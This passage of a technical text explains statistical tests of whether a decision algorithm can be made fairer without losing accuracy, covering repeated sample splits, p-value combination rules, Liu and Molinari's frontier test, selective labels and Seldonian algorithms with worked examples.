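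For example, suppose a rejection is worth $1 million to the analyst and the p-values are independent. If each split costs $1,000, the analyst runs the single-split procedure 77 times and gets a false rejection 98% of the time, but at that price a second run of the median procedure is not worth its cost. If each split costs ten cents, the analyst runs the median procedure about 226,000 times and gets a false rejection 95% of the time. The single split is still worse, but the policymaker would hardly be satisfied with either procedure.

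### Searching over rules, measures and margins

In the game, the analyst can change only the random split, but a real analyst can also try several selection rules, accuracy measures and margins. Each combination has its own median p-value, and the analyst can report the smallest. Using more splits doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the estimate of each median more precise.

Auerbach and colleagues ran three selection rules on the hospital data, with a grid of margins and a second accuracy measure, and reported all the results. Trying another rule after a failure is reasonable, since the first search may have been poor, but stopping at the first success and hiding the failures makes the false-rejection rate much higher than the reported one. With 20 combinations, the general bound on that rate is $20\times5\%=100\%$, which is useless. If the combinations were independent and each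 had the 0.6% rate from the example, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 11%.

A Bonferroni correction would divide the cut-off for the median by 20, lowering it from 0.025 to 0.00125. But the regulator has to know the number of combinations, which the analyst has a reason to understate. Pre-registration avoids this problem. Before seeing the data, the analyst files the selection rule, the measures, the margins, the share of data for training, the number of splits and the significance level. The filing should also fix the seed, the number used to generate the random splits, or say who will draw it. If the regulator draws the seed after the filing, the analyst has no secret runs to choose from. But a fixed seed does not make the result less arbitrary, and *Rank-transformed subsampling* questions whether a finding that depends on one seed counts as replicable.

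An analyst can compare several selection rules without a correction if the comparison uses only the training sample, because it is then part of the search. This does not extend to the measures, which define what counts as an improvement. If the analyst chose them from the data, the question being tested would change from one split to the next.

The choice of margins needs less protection against selective reporting. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to keep the accuracy margins at zero, vary only the fairness margin, and report the largest value at which the test rejects. Suppose also that whenever the test rejects at one margin, it rejects at every easier one. If the true improvement is a 30% cut in unfairness, the analyst can claim more than 30% only if the test also rejects at 30%, so the chance of an exaggerated claim is still at most $\alpha$. If the analyst can vary all three margins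 afterwards, this argument no longer gives a bound of $\alpha$. For a single candidate, the bound becomes $3\alpha$, one $\alpha$ for each requirement.

### Other ways to combine splits

The median rule belongs to a family that Rüger described in 1978. According to *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), he showed that multiplying the $k$-th smallest of $K$ p-values by $K/k$ gives a valid p-value under any dependence among them, as long as $k$ is chosen in advance. Taking $k=1$ gives the Bonferroni correction.

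Suppose seven splits give p-values of 0.012, 0.048, 0.004, 0.021, 0.090, 0.009 and 0.017, in that order. Whether the result is significant at 5% depends on which of the available rules is used.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 2 × 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Median with exact factor | 7/4 × 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Twice the average | 2 × 0.0287 | 0.057 |
| Bonferroni | 7 × 0.004 | 0.028 |
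| Best position, with penalty | 2.59 × 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Smallest running median | 7/4 × 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Smallest running average | 2 × 0.012 | 0.024 |

An analyst who picked the most favourable row afterwards would be p-hacking again.

The "best position" rule comes from Meinshausen and colleagues, who did not want to fix $k$ in advance. The table uses a slightly improved version from *Ancestor regression in structural vector autoregressive models* (2024). This version computes Rüger's p-value for every $k$, takes the smallest, and multiplies it by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$ to correct for the search. With seven splits this factor is 2.59, which is a large penalty if the median would have done well anyway.

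The running rules come from *Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024). Repeated splits give exchangeable p-values, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Gasparin and colleagues show that exchangeability alone can't improve a rule that ignores the order, so the factor of 2 has to stay. This result covers every exchangeable set of p-values, including some that independent random splits cannot produce. The running rules improve on rules that ignore the order by recomputing the median or average after each new split and keeping the smallest value so far. They are valid by a stronger version of Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a running average ever gets too high. The analyst can also stop at any time without fixing $K$ in advance.

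This extra power depends on the first few splits happening to give small p-values. If the same seven p-values arrive in descending order, the running median gives 0.030 and the running average gives 0.057, the same as without the improvement. An analyst who can secretly reorder the splits will put the smallest p-value first. For a contested algorithm, the ordinary median is therefore safer, unless someone other than the analyst controls the order.

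Gasparin and colleagues also show that these rules share a structure based on e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large scores are evidence against it. For the median rule at 5%, each split scores 40 if its p-value is at most 0.025 and 0 otherwise, and the test rejects if the average score is at least 20. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) explains that if a test produces e-values directly, an analyst can average them over splits and reject if the average is at least $1/\alpha$, however the e-values depend on each other. The bootstrap in the improvability test produces p-values, so an analyst would first have to convert them to e-values.

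In simulations with 200 observations and 20 repetitions, *MATCH* found that the Cauchy combination was the most powerful rule overall, followed by Bonferroni. The Cauchy combination transforms the p-values so that very small ones dominate their average. Both rules suit a search that only occasionally finds a good candidate. The median p-value is small only if at least half of the splits give small p-values, so a result based on it is easier to defend when one side suspects the other of having been lucky.

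Ritzwoller and Romano address reproducibility rather than the cut-off. The user chooses a tolerance and an error rate, and the procedure adds splits until the probability that two runs on the same data differ by more than the tolerance falls to about the error rate. In the two-point example, if two analysts each average the z-values from seven splits, their averages differ by more than 0.74 in 5% of cases. Reducing this difference to 0.1 takes about 380 splits each, and 0.01 takes about 38,000. The combined result still needs a valid cut-off, but an analyst who has to meet a strict tolerance gains almost nothing from another secret run.

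*Rank-transformed subsampling*, by Guo and Shah, tries to recover the power that worst-case rules give up. It estimates from the data how the splits depend on one another:

1. Draw many small subsamples from the dataset, each with about $n/\ln n$ people.
2. Repeat the splitting procedure $L$ times within each subsample.
3. Pool all these statistics, rank them, and replace each with the value that its rank would have under the null hypothesis. This removes any real effect but keeps the dependence between splits.
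4. Average the transformed statistics within each subsample. The distribution of these averages gives the cut-off for the average from the full dataset.

Averaging z-values and comparing the result with the usual normal cut-off can double the false-rejection rate, so the cut-off has to be estimated. Under its assumptions, the method's size approaches exactly α. But it is slow. With 14,520 people, the suggested settings give 900 subsamples, so 200 splits in each would require 180,000 searches.

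The method also assumes that a single split's statistic has a known distribution whenever the null hypothesis is true. This assumption fails for the union null, because the p-value's distribution, like the false-rejection rate, depends on how far the candidate is from each of the three boundaries. Guo and Shah's theorem therefore does not cover the improvability test as it stands, but the median rule does.

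### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Cross-validation divides the data into $k$ parts, called folds, and uses each fold to test a model trained on all the others. The repetitions are not independent, although no one appears in two test samples. With ten folds, any two training samples share eight-ninths of their members, and the people who test one model help to train the other nine.

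If the results from any two folds have correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)$$

The usual formula for independent observations instead gives $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/k$ on average. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level falsely rejects about 12% of the time. With 250 folds, the rate is 19% even with a correlation of 0.01.

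In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four algorithms to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend. Joshi calculated fairness measures in each of 250 folds and compared Black and White people with t-tests that treated the folds as separate observations. Some test statistics exceeded 100. The best algorithm was right 73.7% of the time, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points between the groups, for which Joshi reports a test statistic of 14.2. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 250,000 observations. Even if these were all independent people, divided equally between the two groups, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.18 points and the test statistic about 4.

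## Theory of tests that use the whole sample

The split-sample test judges one candidate at a time, so it can miss an improvement if the search for candidates is poor. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) instead estimate the best outcomes that any algorithm could achieve with the available information, and test whether the status quo algorithm already achieves one of them. The analyst does not have to name a candidate or set aside a test sample.

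### The feasible set and the frontier

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, May 2026) sets out the underlying theory. Every algorithm gives each group an average loss, such as its share of wrong decisions. Each algorithm is a point on a graph with group $r$'s error rate on the horizontal axis and group $b$'s on the vertical axis. The feasible set is all the points that some algorithm can reach. It is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because an organisation can choose between two algorithms by tossing a weighted coin for each person.

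A point is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other feasible point is at least as good on all three measures (the two error rates and the gap between them) and strictly better on one.

Suppose a hospital knows only whether a patient had high costs last year and whether the patient has many illnesses. For each type of patient, the table gives the number of wrong decisions per 100 members of each group if the hospital selects that type for its care programme and if it does not.

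| Type of patient | Group $r$, left out | Group $r$, selected | Group $b$, left out | Group $b$, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost, many illnesses | 16 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| High cost, few illnesses | 8 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Low cost, many illnesses | 6 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Low cost, few illnesses | 5 | 45 | 6 | 25 |

The hospital currently selects everyone with high costs. This rule has an error rate of 27% for group $r$ and 36% for group $b$, a gap of nine points.

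Three points determine the frontier. $R$ has the lowest error rate for group $r$. The hospital reaches it by selecting everyone with many illnesses, which gives error rates of 21% for group $r$ and 31% for group $b$. $B$ has the lowest error rate for group $b$. To reach it, the hospital also selects the high-cost patients with few illnesses, which gives error rates of 25% for group $r$ and 28% for group $b$. $F$ has the smallest gap. To reach it, the hospital would also select one in seven of the remaining patients at random, which gives both groups an error rate of 30.7%. The frontier runs from $R$ through $B$ to $F$. The status quo is not on it, because $B$ has lower error rates for both groups and a gap of only three points.

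Moving from $B$ to $F$ makes decisions worse for both groups, and the only benefit is a smaller gap. Liang and colleagues show that this can be justified if and only if the inputs are "group skewed". The inputs in the example are group skewed because group $r$ has the lower error rate at both $R$ and $B$. If each group had the lower error rate at its own best point, the frontier would stop at $B$.

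The same comparison helps decide whether to ban group membership as an input. If $R$ and $B$ favour different groups, a ban makes every point on the frontier worse. Liu and Molinari test whether they do by multiplying the signed gaps at the two points. In the example the product is $(-10)\times(-3)=30$, and only a significantly negative product would be evidence against a ban.

### The support function

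Imagine laying a ruler on the graph at a fixed angle and sliding it from the lower left until it touches the feasible set. The place where it stops gives one value of the support function. Repeating this from every side and at every angle traces the whole outline of the set. In symbols, for a direction $q=(q_r,q_b)$ at right angles to the ruler,

$$h_{\mathcal E}(q)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E}\,(q_r e_r+q_b e_b)$$

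where $\mathcal E$ is the feasible set. The definition uses a maximum, whereas the frontier concerns small errors, so the smallest weighted error is $-h_{\mathcal E}(-q)$.

This value is easy to calculate because the analyst can decide on each type of patient separately. With equal weights on the two groups, leaving out the high-cost patients with few illnesses produces $8+9=17$ errors and selecting them produces $12+6=18$, so the best algorithm leaves them out. Doing the same for the other types gives $R$. If group $b$'s errors count double, the totals become $8+2\times 9=26$ for leaving these patients out and $12+2\times 6=24$ for selecting them, so the best algorithm selects them, which gives $B$.

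Real data have too many combinations of characteristics for a table, so a model has to predict each person's expected loss from each decision. For any weights, the best algorithm still selects a person whenever selection has the lower weighted expected loss. The analyst therefore gets the outline from these predictions, without searching through algorithms.

The statistical theory requires a smoothly curved outline, but the four types of patient give a polygon, which a straight line can touch along a whole side. Liu and Molinari therefore assume that few people are close to a tie between the two decisions, whatever the weights. In their 2024 draft, they suggest adding a little random noise when characteristics are discrete.

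### Cross-fitting and debiased machine learning

If the analyst trained the prediction models and measured the resulting errors on the same people, overfitting would make the feasible set look better than it is. Liu and Molinari's 2025 version deals with this by debiased machine learning, which relies on cross-fitting and makes the final estimate insensitive to small errors in the predictions. As in cross-validation, the analyst splits the sample into folds and uses models trained on the other folds to choose a decision for each person in a fold. The analyst then calculates the loss from each decision using the person's actual outcome, and averages the losses over the whole sample. This uses everyone's data for both training and evaluation, but never uses a person's own outcome to make their prediction.

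The folds are still not independent, but this matters less here because prediction errors have only a small effect on the average loss. Suppose the predicted difference in loss between the two decisions is off by at most five percentage points. The algorithm can then choose wrongly only for people whose true difference is below five points. If they make up 5% of the population, the average loss rises by at most $0.05\times0.05$, or a quarter of a percentage point.

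Prediction errors can therefore shrink more slowly than the sampling error of the final estimate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, require them to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For a sample of 10,000, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, while $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for the sampling error, is 0.01. Penalised regression, boosting and neural networks can meet this requirement under suitable conditions. One part of the predictions must also depend on only a few characteristics, and the analyst must be able to estimate that part accurately everywhere.

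### The separating line

To test the status quo, the analyst considers the improvement region, $\mathcal C$, which contains every point at least as good as the status quo on all three measures, whether or not any algorithm can reach it. In the hospital example, $\mathcal C$ contains all points where group $r$'s error rate is at most 27% and the gap is at most nine percentage points. Together, these limits keep group $b$'s error rate at or below 36%.

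If the status quo is on the frontier, the improvement region and the feasible set touch only at the status quo, and a ruler fits between them. If it is not on the frontier, the two regions overlap and no ruler can separate them. For each direction $q$ of length one, the overlap is

$$h_{\mathcal C}(q)+h_{\mathcal E}(-q)$$

which is the largest weighted error in the improvement region minus the smallest in the feasible set. With a vertical ruler in the example, the improvement region extends to 27% and the feasible set starts at 21%, so the overlap is six points. Every other angle gives a larger overlap. If the hospital already used the algorithm at $B$, a horizontal ruler at 28% would separate the regions and the smallest overlap would be zero. The null hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists is therefore the hypothesis that the smallest overlap is zero.

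The October 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues adds a third axis, so that unfairness can have a different loss from accuracy. An analyst could measure accuracy by wrong decisions and unfairness by the difference in selection rates. The ruler becomes a flat sheet, but the argument is unchanged. Their statistic is

$$T_n=\sqrt n\left(\Big[\max_q\big(q\cdot\hat\varepsilon-\hat h_{\mathcal E}(q)\big)\Big]_+ +\Big[\min_{q_1,q_2\ge0}\big(h_{\mathcal C(\hat\varepsilon)}(q)+\hat h_{\mathcal E}(-q)\big)\Big]_+\right)$$

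where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the status quo's estimated position and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second term is the smallest overlap. The first is the distance by which the status quo appears to lie outside the feasible set. For a real algorithm the true value of the first term is zero, since whatever an existing algorithm achieves is feasible. The term is needed because the same statistic also produces a confidence set for the whole frontier, made up of every point that the test does not reject, and some points on the graph are out of reach.

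### Why the test needs random weights

If the status quo is on the frontier, it is the algorithm with the lowest weighted loss in the direction where the two regions touch. Both parts of the overlap are then averages of the same losses over the same people, so their sampling errors cancel. The statistic therefore tends to zero even after multiplication by $\sqrt n$, which statisticians call a degenerate limit. A distribution concentrated at zero cannot provide a 5% cut-off, and the statistic's remaining variation in a finite sample depends on the small prediction errors that the theory ignores. The statistic in the 2024 draft would have tended to zero even without this cancellation, because it squared the overlap but multiplied it only by $\sqrt n$.

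The remedy is to toss a fair coin for each person. After heads, the person counts 1.5 times in the average for the status quo and 0.5 times in the average for the feasible set. After tails, the weights are the other way round. Everyone still counts once on average, but the sampling errors no longer cancel. If $\Xi_i$ is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails (a Rademacher variable) and $L_i$ is the person's weighted loss, the difference between the two averages under the null hypothesis is approximately

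$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Xi_i\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

This has mean zero and, in large samples, a normal distribution with a positive variance.

The cut-off comes from a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each person an additional random weight from an exponential distribution with mean one. The analyst keeps the fitted predictions, so the machine learning runs only once. The ordinary bootstrap would fail where the statistic has a kink, as it does for an absolute value at zero, so Liu and colleagues calculate numerically how the statistic responds to small changes in the estimates. They prove that, under their assumptions, the false-rejection rate is at most $\alpha$ in large samples.

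According to Liu and colleagues, without the weights the test would, in large samples, never reject a true null hypothesis and always detect an improvement beyond a threshold of practical significance that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The weights give the test a false-rejection rate of $\alpha$ and at least that chance of detecting improvements below the threshold. But they also reduce its power just beyond the threshold from one to only somewhat above $\alpha$.

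In the earlier worked example, with 1,000 people in group $r$, the candidate raised accuracy by four points with a standard error of 0.99 points, which gave a z-value of 4.0. Comparing the same two algorithms with coin-flip weights raises the standard error to 1.66 points and lowers z to 2.4. Restoring the original precision would take 2.8 times as many people with these weights, and twice as many with an even sample split. This calculation covers only one direction and treats the best algorithm as known, so it is not a full comparison of power, but it shows that using the whole sample is not necessarily more efficient than splitting it.

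The result also depends on the coin flips. In this example, even at the one-sided cut-off of 1.645, the test would fail to reject for about 17% of coin-flip sequences on the same data. The test therefore has its own p-value lottery, which an analyst could exploit by trying several seeds in private.

Either term of the statistic can cause a rejection. When the null hypothesis is true, the coin-flip noise enters the two terms with opposite signs, to a first approximation, so about half of the false rejections occur because the status quo looks better than anything feasible. Badly trained predictions make this kind of rejection more likely, because they make the feasible set look smaller than it is. Before concluding that an alternative exists, an analyst should check that the second term caused the rejection.

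### Outcomes seen only for selected people

A lender observes repayment only on the loans it approves, and a court observes missed hearings only among the defendants it releases. This is called the selective labels problem. Accuracy measured only on people with known outcomes can be misleading, because a loan officer may have had good reason to refuse the others.

Liu and colleagues first ask what can be learned from the data without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They consider a yes-or-no outcome, and measure accuracy by wrong decisions and unfairness by the difference in selection rates. Unfairness is then known exactly, because selection rates do not depend on who would have repaid, and only the two error rates are uncertain.

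The analyst needs only one of the infinitely many ways to fill in the missing outcomes, the one least favourable to a replacement. It assumes that the status quo was right about everyone whose outcome is missing, so a replacement is counted as wrong about these people exactly when it disagrees with the status quo. If the status quo is off the frontier even on this assumption, it is off the frontier however the missing outcomes are filled in.

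Suppose a replacement and the status quo disagree about 120 of the 1,000 applicants in one group. The replacement is right about 70 of them and the status quo about 20, and the outcomes of the other 30 are missing. In the worst case, the status quo is right about all 30, and the replacement gains $70-20-30=20$ correct decisions, or two percentage points. In the best case, it gains eight points. If the 30 divide in the same proportion as the 90 with known outcomes, it gains 6.7 points.

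Liu and colleagues prove that when the worst-case test succeeds, a *single* algorithm lowers both groups' error rates for every way of filling in the outcomes, without widening the difference in selection rates. This is stronger than showing that some better algorithm exists for each way of filling them in, since that algorithm could differ each time. They also give a formula for the algorithm with the largest guaranteed gain, where the guarantee is the smaller of the two groups' worst-case gains. Finding it requires minimising a convex function of two numbers, however many characteristics the data contain.

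They also describe every point that could lie on the frontier for some way of filling in the missing outcomes. Together, these points do not form a frontier, because two of them may require contradictory assumptions about the same applicants.

This approach makes no assumption about the reasons for selection, but it requires that among applicants with any given set of characteristics, some repaid and others defaulted. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score has no outcomes for those applicants, so its data do not meet this requirement. The results also describe what could be learned from an unlimited sample. Liu and colleagues are still developing the estimator and the test for finite samples.

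Until then, an analyst could apply the same worst-case reasoning with a split sample. Filling in each missing outcome with the status quo's decision cannot overstate a candidate's accuracy gain. With these measures and zero margins, a rejection by the single-split test would therefore remain valid whatever the true outcomes were.

The second approach assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to the outcome and to group membership. Everyone must also have some chance of having their outcome observed. Researchers can then estimate the frontier for any choice of losses by giving more weight to observed outcomes that were less likely to be observed. For example, if a lender approved a quarter of applicants with a certain record, each approved applicant counts as four.

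The debiased version starts from a prediction for everyone and corrects it where the outcome is known. If $\hat L$ is the predicted loss, $L$ the actual loss, $\pi$ the probability of observing the outcome and $Z$ equals 1 if it was observed, each person contributes

$$\hat L+\frac{Z}{\pi}\,(L-\hat L)$$

If the predicted loss is 0.3 and $\pi=0.25$, a refused applicant contributes 0.3. An approved applicant contributes 3.1 if the algorithm is wrong and −0.9 if it is right. These contributions average 0.3 when the prediction is accurate, but they vary widely when $\pi$ is small.

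The test with random weights then applies as before. The assumption holds if the lender approved applicants by a lottery whose odds depended only on recorded characteristics. It may fail if loan officers used interviews or documents missing from the dataset. In that case, only the worst-case approach is safe.

### Comparison with sample splitting

Auerbach and colleagues claimed that their test improves on the frontier approach by allowing different measures for accuracy and fairness and by working with almost any restriction on the permitted algorithms. They made this comparison in January 2025, using the 2024 draft of Liu and Molinari's paper. Liu and Molinari revised the paper in June 2025, and a further revision was in progress in October 2026.

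The first advantage has mostly gone, since the October 2026 draft allows separate losses. Some measures still fit only the split-sample test. For example, the frontier method works with average losses over a whole group, so it doesn't fit the average need among selected patients, whose denominator changes with the algorithm.

The frontier test compares the status quo with every possible rule based on the chosen inputs. An analyst can narrow this set by removing an input, but not by imposing a capacity limit or requiring that higher income never lower an applicant's chances. The support function is easy to calculate only because each person's decision can be chosen separately. Under a capacity limit, selecting one patient means leaving out another, and a monotonicity requirement like the one on income links the decisions for applicants with different incomes.

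In the hospital example, the status quo selects 77 of every 200 patients (100 from each group), while the algorithm at $B$ selects 119. A rejection by the frontier test might therefore mean only that the hospital could make better decisions with more places, which does not address an accusation about how it fills the places it has. With the split-sample test, the analyst can restrict the search to algorithms that select no more than 77 of every 200.

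The 2026 frontier test also excludes inputs that completely determine group membership. With such inputs, a direction that puts weight only on group $b$'s errors would leave every decision about group $r$ tied.

At zero margins, the two tests address nearly the same hypothesis. The frontier definition counts an alternative that is better on one measure and equal on the others, while Auerbach and colleagues require a strict gain on all three. This difference disappears when the feasible set has a smoothly curved outline, because mixing such an alternative with the status quo gives a point inside the set, and a small move from there improves all three measures. The gains may be tiny, however, and only the split-sample test has margins that require them to be large. Liu and Molinari estimate the distance from the status quo to $F$, but this distance does not measure how much the status quo can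 be improved, since in the hospital example $F$ is worse than the status quo for group $r$.

Poor machine learning reduces the power of the split-sample test but does not affect its size. The frontier test has the right size only if the predictions improve fast enough as the sample grows, which a regulator cannot easily verify. But the frontier test needs no selection rule, and it can estimate the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy for an organisation that has not yet chosen its priorities.

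As with repeated splits, a rejection by the frontier test does not show that any particular algorithm should replace the status quo. The analyst can build an explicit algorithm from the predictions by choosing weights for the three measures. Liu and colleagues show that when the outline is smooth, any algorithm on the frontier randomises for at most a negligible share of people, so the analyst's algorithm makes a definite decision for almost everyone. But the weights have to be chosen so that the algorithm beats the status quo on all three measures, and its performance still needs checking on people whose data were not used to build it.

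## Controlled experiments on held-out tests

The theorems behind held-out tests apply in large samples and under assumptions that real data may not meet. In an experiment, a researcher who knows the right answer can count how often a test gets it wrong. The researcher can know the answer exactly by simulating the population, or approximate it by training on some real records and treating the rest as the population.

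### A simulation near perfect fairness

Auerbach and colleagues proved in Theorem 2 that if the selection rule settles on an algorithm that improves on the current one, the single-split test will almost certainly detect the improvement with enough data. The proof excludes candidates whose unfairness comes arbitrarily close to zero, because the bootstrap is unreliable there. They used a simulation to check whether the fairness test still has reasonable power for those candidates.

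Each simulated person contributes a pair of numbers, $\Gamma_0$ and $\Gamma_1$, whose averages are the gaps between the groups under the status quo algorithm and the candidate. The pairs come from a normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Gamma_0\\ \Gamma_1\end{pmatrix}\sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}1.52\\ \eta\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}10 & 6.85\\ 6.85 & 10.83\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The status quo's unfairness is fixed at 1.52, while the candidate's, $\eta$, ranges from 0 to 1.75. The candidate is fairer only if $\eta$ is below 1.52. Auerbach and colleagues took the status quo's gap and the correlation from one split of the hospital data. They reduced the noise considerably, however, because their test samples had only 100, 200 or 400 people. For each value of $\eta$, they ran the test at the 5% level on 5,000 simulated samples, with 2,000 bootstrap draws for each sample.

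The test controlled false rejections when $\eta$ was 1.52 or more. Power generally rose as the candidate became fairer, but it dipped slightly as $\eta$ approached zero with 100 or 200 people. The dip disappeared with 400 people. Auerbach and colleagues suspect that the dip comes from poorly behaved critical values near perfect fairness.

The correlation between the two gaps, about 0.66, may explain this. When both measured gaps have the same sign, their chance errors partly cancel, and with 100 people the standard error of the fall in unfairness is 0.27. If the candidate's measured gap is clearly negative, the errors reinforce each other and the standard error is 0.59. A candidate with no true gap has a negative measured gap half the time, and the bootstrap then tends to set a higher critical value. By a rough calculation, the power with 100 people is about 98% when $\eta=0.5$ and 90% when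 $\eta=0$. With 400 people, even the larger standard error is only 0.29, so a fall of 1.52 is still easy to detect.

The simulation covers only the fairness test, using a candidate the researchers specified. It has no search, no accuracy requirements and no repeated splits, so it can't show whether the full procedure controls false rejections. The normal distribution also rules out the rare, serious errors that can make the bootstrap fail. The status quo's gap is almost five standard errors from zero even in the smallest sample, so the simulation doesn't cover a status quo that is nearly fair.

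### Seldonian algorithms

Experiments that include the search are older. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a class of training methods that release a model only if it passes a test on data kept out of the search. They called them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerance $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns from the data $D$, the algorithm has to satisfy

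$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Their regression algorithm works as follows:

1. It puts 20% of the data into a sample for choosing a model and 80% into a sample for testing it.
2. In the first sample, it looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test. One version doubles the margin of error in this prediction, because a model that only just qualifies on the data used to choose it will often fail on new data.
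3. It calculates a confidence limit for the chosen model's unfairness in the second sample. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable behaviour.

This uses a split in the same way as the improvability test, but the fairness requirement is a fixed limit instead of a comparison with a status quo. The algorithm optimizes the model for accuracy but does not test its accuracy.

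In the first experiment, Thomas and colleagues invented a population of job applicants and predicted each applicant's aptitude from a résumé score. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average prediction errors, and set a limit of 0.1 on an aptitude scale from −3 to 3. They ran 200 trials at each sample size, from 100 applicants to a million, with a tolerance of 5%.

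A version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation, never returned a model that broke the limit in 200 trials, a result compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%. A version based on the t-test also kept its violation rate below 5%. The t-test version needed about 10,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000. Ordinary regression with a penalty for unfairness always returned a model, but with little data that model often broke the limit, even when the penalty was strong enough to put average unfairness at about 0.1.

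The safety test is stricter than it needs to be. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence limit for the difference, each with an error rate of 2.5%, so that both hold 95% of the time. But a model whose true difference is too high passes only if the upper limit is wrong, and one whose true difference is too low passes only if the lower limit is wrong. The violation rate is therefore at most 2.5%. Each limit could have an error rate of 5%, as in a bioequivalence test, and the algorithm would return more models without exceeding its tolerance.

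### Violation rates on student records

The next experiments used the entrance exam scores and university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Thomas and colleagues predicted whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, and applied five definitions of fairness between men and women. One definition allowed the rates of favourable predictions to differ by at most 15 percentage points. They ran 250 trials at each sample size. In each trial, they drew a training set and checked the resulting model on a larger set drawn from the remaining students.

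The Seldonian algorithms broke the limits in fewer than 5% of trials, for every definition and sample size. Ordinary classification algorithms, which ignore fairness, typically broke them at every sample size. Thomas and colleagues also tested two methods designed to produce fair models, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Each exceeded the permitted rate for some definitions and sample sizes. With small training sets, this happened even for the kinds of fairness they were built to enforce.

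These rates are fairly precise, since 250 trials measure a true rate of 5% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. However, the Seldonian rate includes trials in which the algorithm returned nothing, which can't be violations, so the share of *returned* models that break the limit may be much higher. Suppose that 90% of candidates are unfair and pass the test 5% of the time, while the other 10% are fair and pass 80% of the time. The violation rate is then 4.5%, but 36% of the returned models are unfair. Likewise, if real improvements are rare, a large share of the rejections from an improvability test at the 5% level may be false.

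Thomas and colleagues also predicted the grade averages themselves, with a limit of 0.05 grade points on the difference in average prediction error between women and men. A negative number in the table means that predictions were too low for women relative to men.

| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
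| Regression with a weak fairness penalty | −0.26 |
| Regression with a strong fairness penalty | −0.04 |
| Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression with a strong fairness penalty | 0.01 |

Grades run from 0 to 4, and UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* describes a difference of about 0.3 points as significant discrimination against female students. The Seldonian algorithm removed most of this difference but slightly increased the average squared error. If the average error rises over all students, it must rise for men, women or both. So if ordinary regression were the status quo and squared error the measure of accuracy, the Seldonian model would not count as an improvement at zero margins. It could count as one only if the analyst had agreed beforehand to accept a small loss of accuracy.

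This experiment provides little evidence about violation rates. Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation, leaving out one student each time, so the training sets were almost identical and do not show how much the result would vary with a new sample of students.

### Comparing a new treatment with the current one

Another experiment is closer to an improvability test because it compares candidates with a status quo. Thomas and colleagues simulated the metabolism of a person with type 1 diabetes, who injects insulin before meals. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A formula already in use sets the dose, and the algorithm may replace it only if the data show, with high confidence, that low blood sugar will not become more common.

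Here the algorithm evaluates a short list of $l$ possible replacements without splitting the data. It applies a Bonferroni correction, which gives each replacement and the current formula an error rate of $\delta/(l+1)$. A replacement qualifies if its lower confidence limit for safety is at least as high as the current formula's upper limit. The algorithm then chooses the qualifying replacement with the best predicted overall results.

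In 200 trials, the method never adopted a replacement that made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed harmful changes, although its objective also penalised low blood sugar. This is a strong check because the simulator lets the researchers calculate the effect of any dosing rule instead of estimating it from a few more patients.

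The perfect record is partly due to a strict comparison. If two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, comparing their separate confidence limits requires a difference about 1.4 times as large as testing the difference directly. The improvability test compares the two algorithms directly on the same people, so it should detect smaller gains but has a smaller margin for error.

### Later work on safety tests

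An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the Seldonian guarantee but be useless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also required that, if a fair model exists, the probability of returning one approach 100% as the amount of data grows. This requirement is the counterpart of Auerbach and colleagues' Theorem 2. The paper also extended the constraints to effects that appear only some time after a decision.

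*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the split to a harder problem. An organisation often converts people's records into strings of numbers, called representations, which others use to train their own models. The organisation wants to limit the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions in *every* model that could be built from the representations.

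Testing every possible model is impossible, so Luo and colleagues train an adversary, a model that tries to guess each person's group from the representation. They prove that for yes-or-no predictions $\hat Y$ and two groups coded as $S=0$ and $S=1$,

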